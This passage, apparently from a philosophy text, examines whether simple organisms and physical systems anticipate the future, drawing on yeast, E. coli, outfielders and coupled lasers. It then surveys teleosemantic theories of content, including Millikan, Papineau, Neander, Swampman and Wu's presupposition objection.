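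It is less clear that the cells are responding to anything about the future. Sims describes them as sensitive to a *tendency* in their surroundings, the decline of glucose. But Wang and colleagues also kept BC187 in a mixture they held constant by frequent dilution, and the GAL genes came on almost fully even though glucose was low but not falling. The strains that expressed these genes most strongly in a constant mixture also switched them on earliest when glucose was declining. *Timing and Variability of Galactose Metabolic Gene Activation* likewise reports that, in cells whose glucose was declining, the genes came on about 15 minutes after glucose passed a certain level, and that on average the speed of the decline made no difference.

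Moreover, the galactose was present all along. No strain switched on the genes when glucose was the only sugar, and BC187 was already consuming galactose before the glucose ran out. One could read this as BC187 foreseeing the end of the glucose, or as BC187 being less strict than YJM978 about finishing one sugar before starting on another. On the second reading, it is responding only to what is present.

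The constant mixture also bears on how Sims explains error. On his account, the yeast's content is inaccurate if a small drop in glucose switches on the GAL genes when glucose is plentiful in the environment as a whole. The content then doesn't match what the cell will encounter, and the cell's preparation is wasted. Something close to this happened to BC187 in the constant mixture. It grew at 0.51 doublings per hour, against 0.62 in the same amount of glucose without galactose, and the glucose never ran out. This might be a false forecast or an ordinary response to mixed sugars that happened not to benefit the cell, and the growth rates are consistent with both.

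Sims could accept all of this, because his rule requires only that the cell detect some A that B regularly follows, and a low level of glucose can serve as A. But the yeast results don't establish that the link exists *because* B follows A. To test that, one would break the connection between A and B and see whether the link survives.

### Bacteria in the gut

*Escherichia coli* live in water, soil and the guts of mammals. When an animal swallows a bacterium, it warms up in the mouth and later runs short of oxygen in the gut. *The cognitive cell* describes how Ilias Tagkopoulos and colleagues reproduced these conditions in 2008 to test whether the bacteria could predict the drop in oxygen. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, a sharp rise in temperature made them switch off genes for aerobic respiration. The experimenters then bred bacteria through repeated heat shocks in constantly high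 oxygen, so that warmth no longer meant that oxygen was about to fall. According to Wang and colleagues, the bacteria's responses to warmth and to low oxygen became decoupled.

That is evidence that the link depended on the pairing. But low oxygen also switched on genes for coping with heat, so the link ran in both directions. This fits poorly with a rule about what comes next, because a bacterium that meets low oxygen in the gut has already been through the warming. A two-way link is better suited to tracking that two conditions go together than that one follows the other.

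A second pair of cues in the gut is a better example of anticipation. *E. coli* meets the sugar lactose early in the intestine and the sugar maltose about three hours later. According to the review *Biological Prescience*, the genes for digesting lactose respond only to lactose, whereas those for digesting maltose respond to both sugars. The enzymes for maltose are therefore ready when it arrives, and the one-way response matches the order in which the bacteria meet the sugars. Mitchell, Romano and colleagues, in *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms*, presented this response as an evolved analogue of Pavlovian conditioning.

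Pavlov's dogs stopped salivating at the bell once food no longer followed it, and the researchers looked for a counterpart in bacteria. They used *E. coli* that a colleague had grown in lactose without maltose afterward. The Weizmann Institute's *Exploring the Physical World* reports that after several months the bacteria had evolved to stop switching on their maltose genes in response to lactose.

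The comparison with Pavlov works for the population but not for its members. A dog that stops salivating has changed its behavior in response to its own experience. The explanation for the bacteria does not require any individual in the flask to have changed its response. Variants that lacked the early response arose and took over. The review *Evolutionary ecology meets the antibiotic crisis* takes this as a sign that the response reduced fitness, though a trait that has become useless can also decay even if it does not reduce fitness. Wang and colleagues leave both possibilities open for the heat experiment.

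The evidence is also thin. *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli*, which looked for anticipation across seven carbon sources, counted only two earlier studies reporting it in this species. *Experimental Evolution of Anticipatory Regulation in Escherichia coli* treats anticipatory regulation as a form of crosstalk, in which a signal for one set of genes also affects another. Crosstalk is common in cells, and someone who saw only the molecules could not tell that this instance was useful because maltose comes after lactose.

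Slime moulds might offer a different kind of case. Sims cites a 2008 finding by Tetsu Saigusa and colleagues that they anticipate periodic dry spells. When a change is periodic, earlier occurrences can serve as the cue for the next one, so no separate A is needed. An internal rhythm that had become synchronised with the dry spells would be enough to get the timing right.

The bacteria also raise a problem for Sims's measure of strength. Maltose follows lactose by three hours, while the sequences in the rat hippocampus concern only the run the rat is about to make. If strength depends on how far ahead content reaches, the bacterium ranks above the rat, and a tree that sheds its leaves weeks before the frost ranks above both. Sims offers reach as one of several heuristics, including the format of a representation. But the rat's advantage seems to have nothing to do with reach. The rat can take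 new routes to new goals, while the bacterium has one interval and one response.

### When preparing pays

Whether selection favours an early response depends on how often the expected change arrives. Suppose that preparing costs a cell 2 units of growth and brings in 10 if the change comes. If the change follows the cue with probability p, the average gain from preparing is

10p − 2

which is positive only when p is above 0.2. At p = 0.5 the cell gains 3 units per cue on average, and at p = 0.1 it loses 1. In a flask of lactose with no maltose to come, p is zero and the cell loses 2 every time. These units are invented, but the yeast supply real rates. One hour of BC187's later advantage made up for a little over two hours of its earlier disadvantage.

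A population can also divide the risk among its cells. *Population Diversification in a Yeast Metabolic Program Promotes Anticipation of Environmental Shifts* found that only some of the cells in a culture switched on the GAL genes early. It seems more natural to say that the population is hedging than that each cell is forecasting, because genetically similar cells in the same medium would be making opposite forecasts.

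The arithmetic makes it hard to treat accuracy and usefulness as the same thing. If p = 0.3, a cell that always prepares gains 1 unit per cue on average, although the change fails to come seven times out of ten. If its state means "the change is coming", that state is usually false, and selection favours producing it anyway. Sims holds that accuracy conditions at the weak end coincide with content's contribution to the organism's success in adapting. This works well enough for a single occasion, since false alarms also waste resources, but over many occasions the habit is adaptive and mostly inaccurate. This gives some support to Burge's distinction between practical failure and inaccuracy. One could reply that the state means only "the change is fairly likely", but then a false alarm is no longer an error.

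### Catching a ball without predicting where it lands

The single-cell cases don't settle whether anticipation requires a stand-in for the future. Stepp and Turvey (2009), in *On strong anticipation*, argue that it doesn't. They define anticipation as one thing staying ahead of another in phase, and distinguish two kinds. In model-based anticipation, a system runs a model of what it anticipates, as Craik and Rosen proposed. In coupling-based anticipation, the system stays ahead because of its link to what it anticipates, and nothing computes a future state. The mathematician Daniel Dubois calls the first kind weak and the second strong, but Sims uses those adjectives in an unrelated sense.

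A baseball outfielder running to catch a high ball might estimate the ball's speed and angle, work out where it will land, and run there. He could instead use a strategy called optical acceleration cancellation, in which he watches the ball's image rise and runs so that the image keeps rising at a steady speed.

An example shows why this gets him to the right place. Suppose the ball travels horizontally at 15 metres per second and lands 60 metres away after 4 seconds. If gravity is 10 metres per second squared, and we ignore air resistance and the fielder's height, the ball is 15, 20 and 15 metres high after 1, 2 and 3 seconds. Imagine an upright sheet of glass one metre in front of the fielder's eye, with a mark where the ball appears on it. The height of the mark in metres is the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from him.

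| Where the fielder stands | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m (ball will go over his head) | 0.43 | 1.00 | 3.00 | speeds up |
| 60 m (ball will come to him) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 | steady |
| 75 m (ball will drop in front) | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.50 | slows down |

If the ball's image is speeding up, the fielder should back away, and if it is slowing down, he should run in. A fielder who keeps correcting this way will reach the landing spot when the ball does, without ever working out where that spot is. A rival hypothesis, which covers balls hit to one side, is that the fielder runs so that the ball's image follows a straight line. Stepp and Turvey don't need to decide between the two, because neither involves a prediction.

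They go further and deny that the fielder uses the image to represent anything. They argue that representation runs one way, since a map represents a town but the town doesn't represent the map. On their view, the steadiness of the image and the accuracy of the fielder's heading depend on each other too closely for one to represent the other. This argument seems to rule out too much. The temperature of a room and the reading on its thermostat also depend on each other, and the reading can still misrepresent the temperature. The fielder's visual system has to register whether the image is speeding up, and that may well involve representing something *present*. But the example does show that he can reach the landing place on time without representing it.

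### A laser that runs ahead of its driver

The lasers of Stepp and Turvey's other main example have no eyes and no strategy. One laser, the transmitter, receives its own output back after a delay T, which can make its intensity vary chaotically. A second laser, the receiver, gets the transmitter's output with negligible delay. If x is the state of the transmitter and y the state of the receiver, a simplified description is

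dx/dt = −a x(t) − b sin x(t−T)

dy/dt = −a y(t) − b sin x(t)

where a and b are constants. Influence runs only from x to y, yet y comes to match what x will be doing T seconds later. *Synchronization of Chaos* (2017) gives the derivation, which takes only a few lines. Write the transmitter's equation for the later time t+T:

dx(t+T)/dt = −a x(t+T) − b sin x(t)

The last term is now the same as in the receiver's equation. Let D(t) be the gap between the receiver now and the transmitter later, so that D(t) = y(t) − x(t+T). Subtract one equation from the other, and the sine terms cancel:

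dD/dt = −a D(t), and so D(t) = D(0) e^(−at)

If a is positive, the gap shrinks steadily towards zero, however erratically the transmitter behaves. With a = 1 per second, the gap falls to about 1% of its starting size in 4.6 seconds.

The receiver can run ahead of the transmitter without any influence from the future, because the transmitter's present state affects the receiver immediately but affects the transmitter itself only after a delay. Similarly, if a cook writes himself notes and acts on each one two minutes later, an assistant who reads each note as he writes it and acts at once will always be two minutes ahead of him, without having to predict anything.

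Stepp and Turvey present a 2001 experiment with two diode lasers as an implementation of the one-way equations. But in *Exact anticipating synchronization in bi-directionally coupled time-delayed systems*, three of the four experimenters, Shahverdiev, Sivaprakasam and Shore, describe lasers that influenced each other. The receiver's lead equalled the time light took to travel between the lasers and did not depend on the transmitter's feedback delay, whereas in the equations the lead is the feedback delay. Their two-way theory explains the results only in special cases. *Experimental synchronization of mutually coupled semiconductor lasers with optoelectronic feedback*, by Chiang, Chen and Liu, also used lasers coupled both ways, and reports that a predictable relation between the delays produced either anticipated or retarded synchronisation. Given this mixed evidence, the one-way equations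 are best taken as a proof that such anticipation is possible.

Anticipated synchronisation can also occur without lasers and with the delay in the receiver instead of the transmitter. In this arrangement, a coupling term proportional to x(t) − y(t−T) pushes the receiver until its past state matches the transmitter's present one, so its present state matches the transmitter's future one. Ortiz del Campo, Galla and Toral (2026), in *Anticipated synchronization in systems with distributed delay*, list demonstrations in electronic circuits, electrochemical systems and neuronal circuits. They also show that the conditions can be narrow. In one of their simulations, of two damped oscillators, the receiver ran ahead of the transmitter when the average delay was 0.8, about an eighth of a cycle. At 1.1 it lost synchrony, and at 1.4 its swings grew without limit.

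### Whether the receiver is itself a model

An obvious objection is that the receiver is itself a model of the transmitter by Craik's standard. The two lasers have the same a and b in the equations, so the receiver is close to a working copy of the transmitter's dynamics.

Stepp and Turvey partly answer this. They coupled a simple oscillator, with two variables, to a chaotic system with three, and the oscillator still ran ahead. They also argue that the anticipation belongs to the pair, since it disappears if one separates the equations. But they found that any mismatch between the two systems makes the anticipation less reliable, as one would expect if it depended partly on resemblance. This leaves them with the narrower claim that the receiver has no *separate* model to use. It doesn't calculate a future state of the transmitter and then adjust to it, as Rosen's definition requires an anticipatory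 system to do.

The coupled systems also complicate Clark and Grush's criterion of decoupling. When Stepp and Turvey cut the connection in a simulation, the receiver kept up its anticipatory rhythm for a while before drifting away. They compare this with daily rhythms in living things, which often continue for a time in constant light or darkness and then fade, as the rhythm of carbon dioxide output does in one duckweed. Slime moulds may be another example, if they use an internal rhythm to keep time with dry spells. An oscillator can therefore pass a crude test of decoupling just because it takes time to settle. Grush's emulator does more than persist when it runs offline, because the brain can use its results, whereas an oscillator running down has no such use. This suggests that use is the important part of working offline.

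### What separates the yeast from the laser

The receiving laser anticipates events more precisely than any yeast, but few people would say that it is directed at the transmitter's future. The obvious differences between the laser and the cells have little to do with anticipation. Experimenters set up the laser's link, whereas selection maintained the bacterium's link between lactose and maltose, which was lost once maltose no longer followed lactose. Preparing early or late also changes how fast a yeast population grows, while the laser doesn't benefit from running ahead.

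Cells can also get things wrong in a way that is hard to find in a laser. Stepp and Turvey describe a driver that abruptly changes course and "fools" the receiver, which then makes a substantial "error", and they compare this with a failed prediction. Their quotation marks are appropriate because, although the receiver didn't match what the driver did next, nothing about the receiver makes matching the driver the right result. For cells, a standard of success could come from the history of the link or from what is at stake for the organism, so the possibility of error may depend on one of those.

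Stepp and Turvey examine a mathematical model of Pavlovian learning in which an animal that has learned a warning signal for cold starts to shiver before the cold arrives. They show that the model contains the same kind of delayed coupling as their other examples. If they are right, a learned link can be a coupling. A conditioned animal and a laser might then work by similar mechanisms and differ in how the link arose and what depends on it.

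The lactose genes in *E. coli* can help show whether anticipation adds anything, because their response has the other features (a selected link, a stake and a way of going wrong) without anticipation. The genes respond to lactose while it is there, presumably because bacteria that did so left more descendants, and the response affects how well the cell grows. It can also misfire. If a chemist added a molecule that triggered the same genes but that the cell couldn't digest, the cell would make its enzymes for nothing.

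By Sims's criterion, this is a mere reaction without intentionality, while the response to lactose that prepares the cell for maltose has intentionality. He reasons that representations stand in for absent things, so a response to something present doesn't need one. But whether representation requires absence is the question in dispute. Without that premise, it is hard to see why a response to lactose should be about something if it is for digesting maltose in three hours, but about nothing if it is for digesting lactose now.

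Anticipation does make aboutness easier to see. When lactose switches on the lactose genes, the cause of the response and its apparent object are the same substance, so an observer need not mention an object at all. In the maltose response, the cause and the apparent object differ, and one can't explain why the response exists without mentioning maltose. This favours the most modest claim about anticipation, that it is a sign of intentionality and not what intentionality consists in.

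History and stake don't always go together, either. During the first weeks in the lactose flask, the bacteria still had a response that selection had shaped for the arrival of maltose, but it no longer benefited them. If history fixes content, those bacteria were wrong about maltose every time they met lactose. If content depends on what currently keeps the organism alive, it is doubtful that their response was still about maltose.

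## How teleosemantics derives content from selected function

Most versions of teleosemantics hold that history fixes content, because they take a trait's function to be its selected-effect function, the effect for which selection favoured it. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, and the noise made no difference, so only pumping is a function. Millikan's *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) extends the idea beyond biology by taking the function of a type of thing to be whatever things of that type have been doing that explains why they keep being reproduced. Jacob's *Millikan’s Teleosemantics and Communicative Agency* gives the example of screwdrivers, which people keep making because earlier ones turned screws. Hearts and screwdrivers can fail to perform their functions, so a function supplies a standard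 of success, and nobody had to set the standard for hearts.

### From function to content

In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) uses the alarm calls of vervet monkeys to explain how content derives from function. Vervets in Kenya have separate calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and other vervets respond by running into the trees, looking up or looking down, respectively. The monkey that calls is the producer of the signal, and the monkey that responds is its consumer. Looking up helps if an eagle is coming, so the eagle call means that there is an eagle, even if clouds and low-flying aircraft often trigger it.

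Producer and consumer can also be two parts of one animal, such as a monkey's visual system and the system that controls its movements. In either case the derivation goes like this:

1. A producer makes a signal, R, and a consumer responds to R with some behaviour, B.
2. The consumer has the function of achieving some end, E, because achieving E is what kept consumers of this kind in existence.
3. B reliably leads to E when a certain condition, C, holds.
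4. Making R when C holds therefore helped the consumer, and selection kept the pair for that reason. Making R when C holds is now the producer's function.
5. R represents C. It is true if C holds and false otherwise.

The first four steps don't mention meaning. Papineau allows that the consumer "interprets" the signal, but only in the sense that it acts in a way that suits C. If interpreting the signal meant having a further thought about it, that thought's content would need explaining too, and the explanation would never end.

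### Why a signal can be usually false

The derivation doesn't require the producer to be reliable, and this is the theory's main advantage over accounts based on correlation. The standard example in the literature is a frog that snaps its tongue at small dark things moving past. Suppose that one snap in ten catches a fly worth 20 units of energy, and that each miss costs 1 unit. The average gain per snap is

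(0.1 × 20) − (0.9 × 1) = 1.1

If catching a fly gains a frog 20 times what a miss loses, selection will favour snapping as long as more than one snap in 21 catches a fly. It will therefore favour a frog that misses nine times out of ten, even though a signal meaning "fly" would be false each time it missed. The misses don't help to explain why frogs have the signal, because a frog that only missed would lose by snapping. Frogs have the signal because of the flies they caught, so its content is "fly".

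Many things selected for a function rarely perform it. Millikan's example is the eyeblink reflex, which may go off uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye. Papineau's is sperm, nearly all of which die without fertilising an egg.

The same reasoning connects usefulness to accuracy in cells that prepare for a change that usually fails to come. Preparing benefits these cells on average despite the frequent false alarms, which made usefulness and accuracy seem unconnected. Teleosemantics ties accuracy to the source of the benefit that kept the cells preparing. That benefit came entirely from the occasions when the change did come, even if those occasions were rare.

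Critics such as Burge argue that truth and biological success can fail to coincide in other ways too. Papineau considers a thirsty monkey that sets off for a stream it believes has water in it. The stream is dry, but the monkey finds a pool on the way. The monkey's thirst-quenching system has succeeded, but the belief has not performed its own function, which was to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream.

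A harder case is a belief that helps *because* it is false. Suppose most people overrate their social standing, and that this has the function of keeping them enterprising. Papineau replies that such a belief has two functions, as an earlobe might serve both hearing and cooling, and that the one that fixes its content is guiding action towards whatever the person currently wants. Someone who enters a popularity contest for the prize money because she overrates her popularity will probably not win it. This reply is reasonable, but the theory still needs a principled way to say which of a state's functions fixes its content, without relying on our already knowing what the belief means.

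### Where the versions differ

In Millikan's version, content depends mainly on what the consumer of a representation needs. A belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet is true if there is one, because the umbrella must be there for the belief to help its owner stay dry in the way such beliefs are supposed to. Millikan also explains how a state that has never occurred before can have a function. A chameleon's skin has the function of matching whatever is behind the animal, so when the chameleon sits on a branch of a new shade of brown, its new colour has the function of matching that branch. In the same way, a mechanism for forming beliefs can give a function to a belief that nobody has held before.

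Papineau agrees about consumers but gives desires a special place. The function of a desire for water is to get water into the body, and the desire performs this function even if a faulty stomach then prevents the water from doing any good. Beliefs that guide the pursuit of a desire therefore represent the conditions under which the desire will be satisfied, whether or not satisfying it aids survival. This lets the theory explain why truth matters in everyday life. If someone believes there are lobsters in a bay and puts her traps there, the truth of her belief explains her catch.

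In Fred Dretske's early work, a state carried information about something only if that thing was certain to be present when the state occurred, which made error impossible. He later held that a state represents something if it has the *function* of indicating it, and that learning can supply the function. Suppose a young bird eats an orange-and-black butterfly and gets sick. A state in its visual system had occurred whenever such butterflies were nearby, and because the state indicated them, learning now makes it trigger avoidance. If a harmless mimic later sets off the state, the state misrepresents it.

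Jacob reports two objections Millikan made to this approach. First, the information a signal carries depends on its causes, whereas a function is always an effect, so carrying information cannot be a signal's function. Second, if information requires certainty, no animal could learn anything from a sign. She points out that the same tracks may mean quail in one area and pheasants in the next, and that an animal can learn from them as long as it keeps track of where it is.

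Like Dretske, Karen Neander focuses on causes, but she assigns the function to the producer, the mechanism that makes a perceptual state. The state represents what this mechanism has the function of responding to. This seems to avoid the first of Millikan's objections, because responding to something is what the mechanism does. It also changes what counts as an error. The frog's signal is false if it fires when nothing small and dark is moving, perhaps because of an injury, but not when a speck of dirt goes by.

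Nicholas Shea widens the range of processes that can supply a function. On his account, internal states represent when they stand in some usable relation to the world, such as correlation, and the system's internal processes use that relation to perform a task. Natural selection and learning can each make an outcome a task, because each stabilises the behaviour that produces it. *Representation in Cognitive Science by Nicholas Shea* notes that a behaviour can also be stabilised simply because it helps the creature to persist, as when earthworms make the soil around them better for themselves. This brings his account close to theories that ground functions in how a living system maintains itself. He still needs functions to determine which of the many things a system does count as successes. In a reply to critics, he presents this as a question for the theorist, not one on which cognitive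 scientists are the authority.

These additions matter most for human minds. Papineau remarks that no genes have been selected to make him want a new iPhone. If only genetic selection could confer functions, teleosemantics would explain the frog's signal but very little of what people think about.

### Fly, food, or small dark thing

The philosopher Jerry Fodor used the frog to argue that functions don't fix content precisely enough. A healthy frog snaps at any small, dark, moving thing. We could equally say that its visual system is for detecting flies or for detecting small, dark, moving things, which in its habitat are often flies.

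Papineau's first answer is that catching a speck of dirt does a frog no good. But by itself, this answer would equally allow the signal to mean "stomach filler", "nutrient source" or "reproduction enhancer". Catching a fly does no good unless the frog swallows it, swallowing it does no good unless it contains nutrients, and nutrients do no good to the frog's lineage unless the frog reproduces. Millikan's approach is usually read as favouring something like "frog food".

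Frogs seem to lack desires, whose content could otherwise settle what their perceptual states represent. Separate channels guide a frog's prey-catching, obstacle avoidance and escape from looming threats, and damage to the visual system can impair one without the others, so the frog doesn't seem to have a central store of beliefs that serves a set of desires.

Papineau instead uses Neander's idea that each part of an organism has a function specific to it. The heart's specific function is to pump, since circulating oxygen also depends on the lungs and may fail because of them. Likewise, the frog's prey-catching system has performed its specific function once it has caught a fly, even if the frog then fails to swallow it. The signal belongs to that system, so it means "fly". Papineau had thought the content indeterminate in 2003, but this argument changed his mind.

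Neander took the same idea one step further. If the prey-catching system isn't responsible for the stomach's failures, the eye isn't responsible for the error when a speck looks just like a fly. She concluded in 1995 that the signal means "small, black thing". Papineau objects that she wrongly assumed that a healthy trait cannot fail merely because its surroundings are unhelpful. Sperm support his objection, since a healthy sperm usually fails to fertilize an egg. But his own argument also relies on asking which part is responsible for a failure, and he gives no independent reason to stop at the tongue rather than continue to the eye.

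Experiments on frogs don't decide between Neander's theory and consumer theories. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) discusses studies in which frogs hunted cardboard cutouts that shared only the general shape and movement of worms, which suggests that prey detection depends on those features alone. Neander can treat this as evidence about what the signal represents, while a consumer theorist will say it shows only how easily things other than prey can trigger the signal. With the numbers used earlier, both sides agree about which snaps were at flies, but the consumer theorist counts the signal as false 90 times in 100, while Neander counts it as true every time.

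An imaginary case from Paul Pietroski challenges consumer-based theories. Creatures called kimu have a single enemy, the snorf, which hunts at dawn. A mutation makes some kimu detect red things and approach them, so they climb hills to see the sunrise and thereby escape the snorf, which climbs badly. The mutation benefits them only because it helps them avoid the snorf, so a consumer-based theory implies that the kimu's state means something like "no snorf here". Pietroski thinks it obviously means "red".

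Papineau thinks that people who share this intuition are imagining a creature with general-purpose vision. If the state also helped kimu find apples and avoid blood, redness would be the condition that explained all these successes. But if the state has only ever helped kimu avoid one danger, he sees nothing odd in describing it by that danger. He seems right about creatures with general-purpose vision, but the other case remains a real problem for his view, because a kimu might have the state without ever having met a snorf or being able to recognise one.

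### Content without anticipation

The frog's signal concerns something in front of the frog when it snaps, whether the signal means "fly", "food" or "small dark thing". The frog doesn't have to expect anything. So if teleosemantics is true, representing what is not yet present isn't necessary for proto-intentionality.

Millikan thinks Brentano was right to associate intentionality with the non-existent, but only in the sense that a theory of representation must explain how misrepresentation can occur. Even a signal that is only ever about the present can misrepresent.

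Millikan's main example of a signal that both directs and describes is a hen's food call. The call exists because chicks come and eat when they hear it, so it has directive content, roughly "come here now and eat". It works only if there is food where the hen is calling, so it also has descriptive content, roughly "here's food now". Millikan names these signals after the pushmi-pullyu, the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories that faces both ways.

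A two-sided signal is more than a fact and an order joined together. Someone who believes there is food in the kitchen will go there only if she also wants to eat, and she has to combine the belief and the desire through a simple inference. A chick needs neither the belief nor the inference, because the call directly prompts it to walk. Millikan therefore regards two-sided signals as more primitive than beliefs or desires, and suggests that vervet calls and honeybee dances are further examples.

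When the hen calls, however, the chicks have not yet eaten. The directive half of the call is satisfied only by something that happens later, so a defender of the anticipation view could say that even this signal represents what is not yet there. Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if simple representations are two-sided, the core claims of teleosemantics imply that *all* representations are. Although he does not intend it, this would extend the reply to every representation, since each would have a side that concerns something still to be brought about.

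Artiga presents this as a problem for Millikan, who held that two-sided signals were only one kind of representation. Even if he is right, his point would do little to support the anticipation view. The call gets its directive content from what earlier calls did to earlier chicks, and neither hen nor chick needs a state that stands in for the meal as the emulator's estimate stands in for the position of an arm. Every signal with this sort of function, including a bacterium's response to lactose that is already there, would meet the requirement that intentional states concern the future. The requirement could then no longer separate minds from mere reactions, as it was meant to.

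### Wanted and future states

The theory doesn't require content about the future, but it allows such content in desires, which it treats as directive representations. On Millikan's definition, a representation is directive if it has the function of guiding whatever uses it to bring about the condition it represents. Most desires may go unsatisfied, and some, such as the desire to square the circle, can never be satisfied. The systems for forming and using desires need only have survived because fulfilled desires sometimes benefited their owners, so even a wish for rain tomorrow gets its content from past selection.

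If someone intends to be in Glasgow on Friday, her intention helps to get her there. She can also treat it as information about where she will be and arrange her other plans around it. For this reason, Millikan thinks that intentions probably both direct action and describe the future.

Ward (2026) sets a stricter standard for directive representation. Such representation helps to explain how a system achieves an outcome when circumstances vary, so a directive state must contribute to the outcome without being tied to any particular behaviour. For example, a person who wants to be in Glasgow can take the bus if the train is cancelled. A state that can trigger only one movement would not qualify. If Ward is right, far fewer creatures represent what they want than Millikan's definition suggests. The simplest creatures might have only descriptive content, or perhaps no content, since Millikan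 thinks a pure description is useless without a goal to combine it with.

Descriptions can also concern the future. A beaver slaps the water with its tail when it detects danger. *PHL471*, lecture notes on Millikan's "Biosemantics", remarks on her "odd claim" that even a slap is articulate because it happens at a time and a place.

The slap's content depends on a rule that maps the time and place of the slap to the time and place of the danger. A slap at time t means danger at time t, so a slap at another moment would have a different content.

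Nothing in the derivation of content requires the two times to be the same. The rule could equally be

R at time t is true if C holds at time t + d

where d is some fixed delay. For the beaver, d is zero. For the gut bacterium that begins making enzymes for maltose when it meets lactose, d is about three hours. The enzymes pay off only if maltose arrives later, so the condition that makes the behaviour succeed lies in the future. If lactose sets off the response at noon, the state is true if maltose arrives at about three o'clock and false if it doesn't. The bacterium needs no model of the gut to have a state with this content, only a suitable history.

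On a consumer-based theory, the bacterium's state can be about maltose. But on Neander's theory, a perceptual state represents something that the producer responds to, and nothing can respond to maltose that hasn't arrived. Applied to the bacterium, her approach suggests that the state means "lactose now". Whether simple organisms represent the future therefore depends on the same dispute that seemed minor in the case of flies.

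Sims objects that two-sided signals leave out anticipation. They describe how the world is and direct a response to it, whereas the states that interest him describe how the world *will be* and direct preparation for it. He is right about Millikan's usual examples, but the delay in the mapping rule supplies what he says is missing. His own rule for simple organisms, on which a state triggered by A is directed at B because B has regularly followed A, looks like a special case of a mapping rule with a delay. He also claims that a state must be anticipatory to have content, which rests on the premise that cognition is fundamentally anticipatory. Teleosemantics does not support that premise, since it treats a delay of zero and a delay of three hours the same way.

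A fixed delay can't account for flexible anticipation, such as that of rats whose hippocampal sequences traced new routes to a goal that moved from day to day. The kind of function illustrated by the chameleon is more useful here, and Papineau applies it to honeybees, whose dances indicate the direction and distance of nectar. Even a dance that has never occurred before has a function, because the system of dancing has one. Likewise, a new sequence in a rat's hippocampus could represent a new route if the system that produces such sequences has the function of guiding journeys.

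It is unclear whether it has that function, because the evidence on replay conflicts. If selection favoured these sequences because they help rats choose where to go, a sequence can represent the coming run. If it favoured them because they maintain memories of the arena, the same firing might represent only a path that exists there, whether or not the rat is about to take it. On a teleosemantic view, recordings of the cells' activity before a run can't settle which of these a sequence represents without evidence about what the sequences are for.

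### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, assembles a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being. This Swampman walks out of the swamp, steps around trees and appears to hold conversations. But he has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so no part of him has a selected-effect function. If content requires such functions, he doesn't believe there is a tree in front of him, even when he steps around it.

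Teleosemanticists usually accept this and reply that a good theory can overrule intuition, as it did when people counted whales as fish. Papineau now prefers to say that teleosemantics is a claim about what representation turns out to be in the actual world, and was never an analysis of the ordinary concept. He compares it to chemistry's discovery of what water is. Chemists needn't worry about an imaginary liquid that resembles water but has a different composition. He concedes, however, that if a Swampman really existed, teleosemantics would be false.

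That concession makes it important that no real creature resembles Swampman. Papineau argues that helpful and complex mechanisms never arise by pure chance, which is surely true of whole people but less obviously true of small changes. Suppose a mutation makes a frog the first in its lineage to duck when a shadow passes over. Its ducking works as well as its descendants' will after a thousand generations of selection, but only theirs involves a signal with a selected function. Teleosemanticists can say that the first frog's signal has no content yet. This is easier to accept about a frog's reflex than about a man who seems to be discussing the weather, but it implies that two animals could behave identically, for the same physical reasons, even though only one of them represents anything.

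The reliance on history also fits awkwardly with how scientists work. Rosa Cao observes that cognitive scientists and neuroscientists posit representations freely, while on these theories what a system represents depends on how it came to be and not just on how it works now. The researchers who decoded rats' positions from place cells did not first investigate how those cells evolved. Papineau answers that working out what a complicated mechanism does nearly always involves asking what its parts are for. He uses watches as a comparison. Someone could insist that anything that keeps time is a watch, even if nobody designed it, but every actual watch had a designer, and a person trying to understand one has to think about what the designer intended. This gives scientists a good reason to take an interest in history, but it is a weaker reason to think that history is part of what representation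 *is*.

Godfrey-Smith (1998) observes in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)* that these theories are controversial because they depend on history, but have the advantage of explaining error and unreliable representation. The dependence on history makes that explanation possible, because past successes set the standard that a present signal can fail to meet. It is less of a problem for versions that allow recent history to count. If learning or the creature's own persistence can confer functions, as Shea holds, Swampman might acquire his first representations soon after he comes into existence.

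### Whether the theory presupposes what it explains

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, accepts that teleosemantics may explain *which* content a representation has, but denies that it explains how a system without representations first acquires them. Wu argues that the problem lies in the consumer, not in natural selection, which involves no representation. A state is eligible for content only if it is already part of an organisation that uses it to guide behaviour, and Wu takes this to mean using it *as* a guiding representation. The theory would then presuppose representation, whose origin it was supposed to explain.

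Wu distinguishes this fault from the ordinary incompleteness of every theory. Early geneticists could explain inheritance by genes without knowing what genes were made of, because the chemistry of genes was a separate question. But explaining the *first* replicator by appeal to replication would assume that a replicator already existed. Wu makes a similar complaint about Dretske, whose learning period requires a system that already has a suitable causal and functional organisation.

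The charge seems mistaken for simple cases. Suppose a mutation in an ancestor of the frog connects a muscle that moves the tongue to a nerve that fires when small dark things pass. The tongue moves because the nerve fires, and we can describe this fully without saying that anything uses the firing as a representation. Some of these movements catch flies, the frogs that make them leave more descendants, and after enough generations the connection exists because of the flies it caught. At that point it has a function and, according to teleosemantics, content. Organised use came first, but only in the sense that one part of the animal affected another in a helpful way, and an account of how representation begins may assume that much.

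The charge has more force against a richer kind of representation, which Wu says is the real target. A state is of this kind only if its errors count as failures within the system's own organisation, not only in an observer's judgement. A selected function provides a standard that doesn't depend on observers, but that standard comes from the history of the frog's ancestors, and the theory doesn't require the frog to register that a signal was false. To explain how a creature could detect its own errors, the theory needs a further mechanism, such as one that compares what the creature expected with what happened.

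## Content fixed by prediction and its errors

Some philosophers think that a creature's states have content because the creature can compare its predictions with what happens and find them wrong. They call such mistakes system-detectable error, meaning error that the creature itself, and not only an observer, can register. If they are right, at least some content comes from anticipation.

### Indications of what an animal can do

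Mark Bickhard, a philosopher and psychologist, calls his version of the idea interactivism. *Interactivism* starts from the fact that animals have to choose what to do. A bacterium hardly chooses, since swimming away from sugar triggers a tumble. But a frog may have two flies and a worm within reach while a hawk's shadow passes overhead, and it needs to keep track of the actions open to it so that it can select one. Bickhard holds that representation begins with the states that keep track of these actions, which he calls indications of possible interactions.

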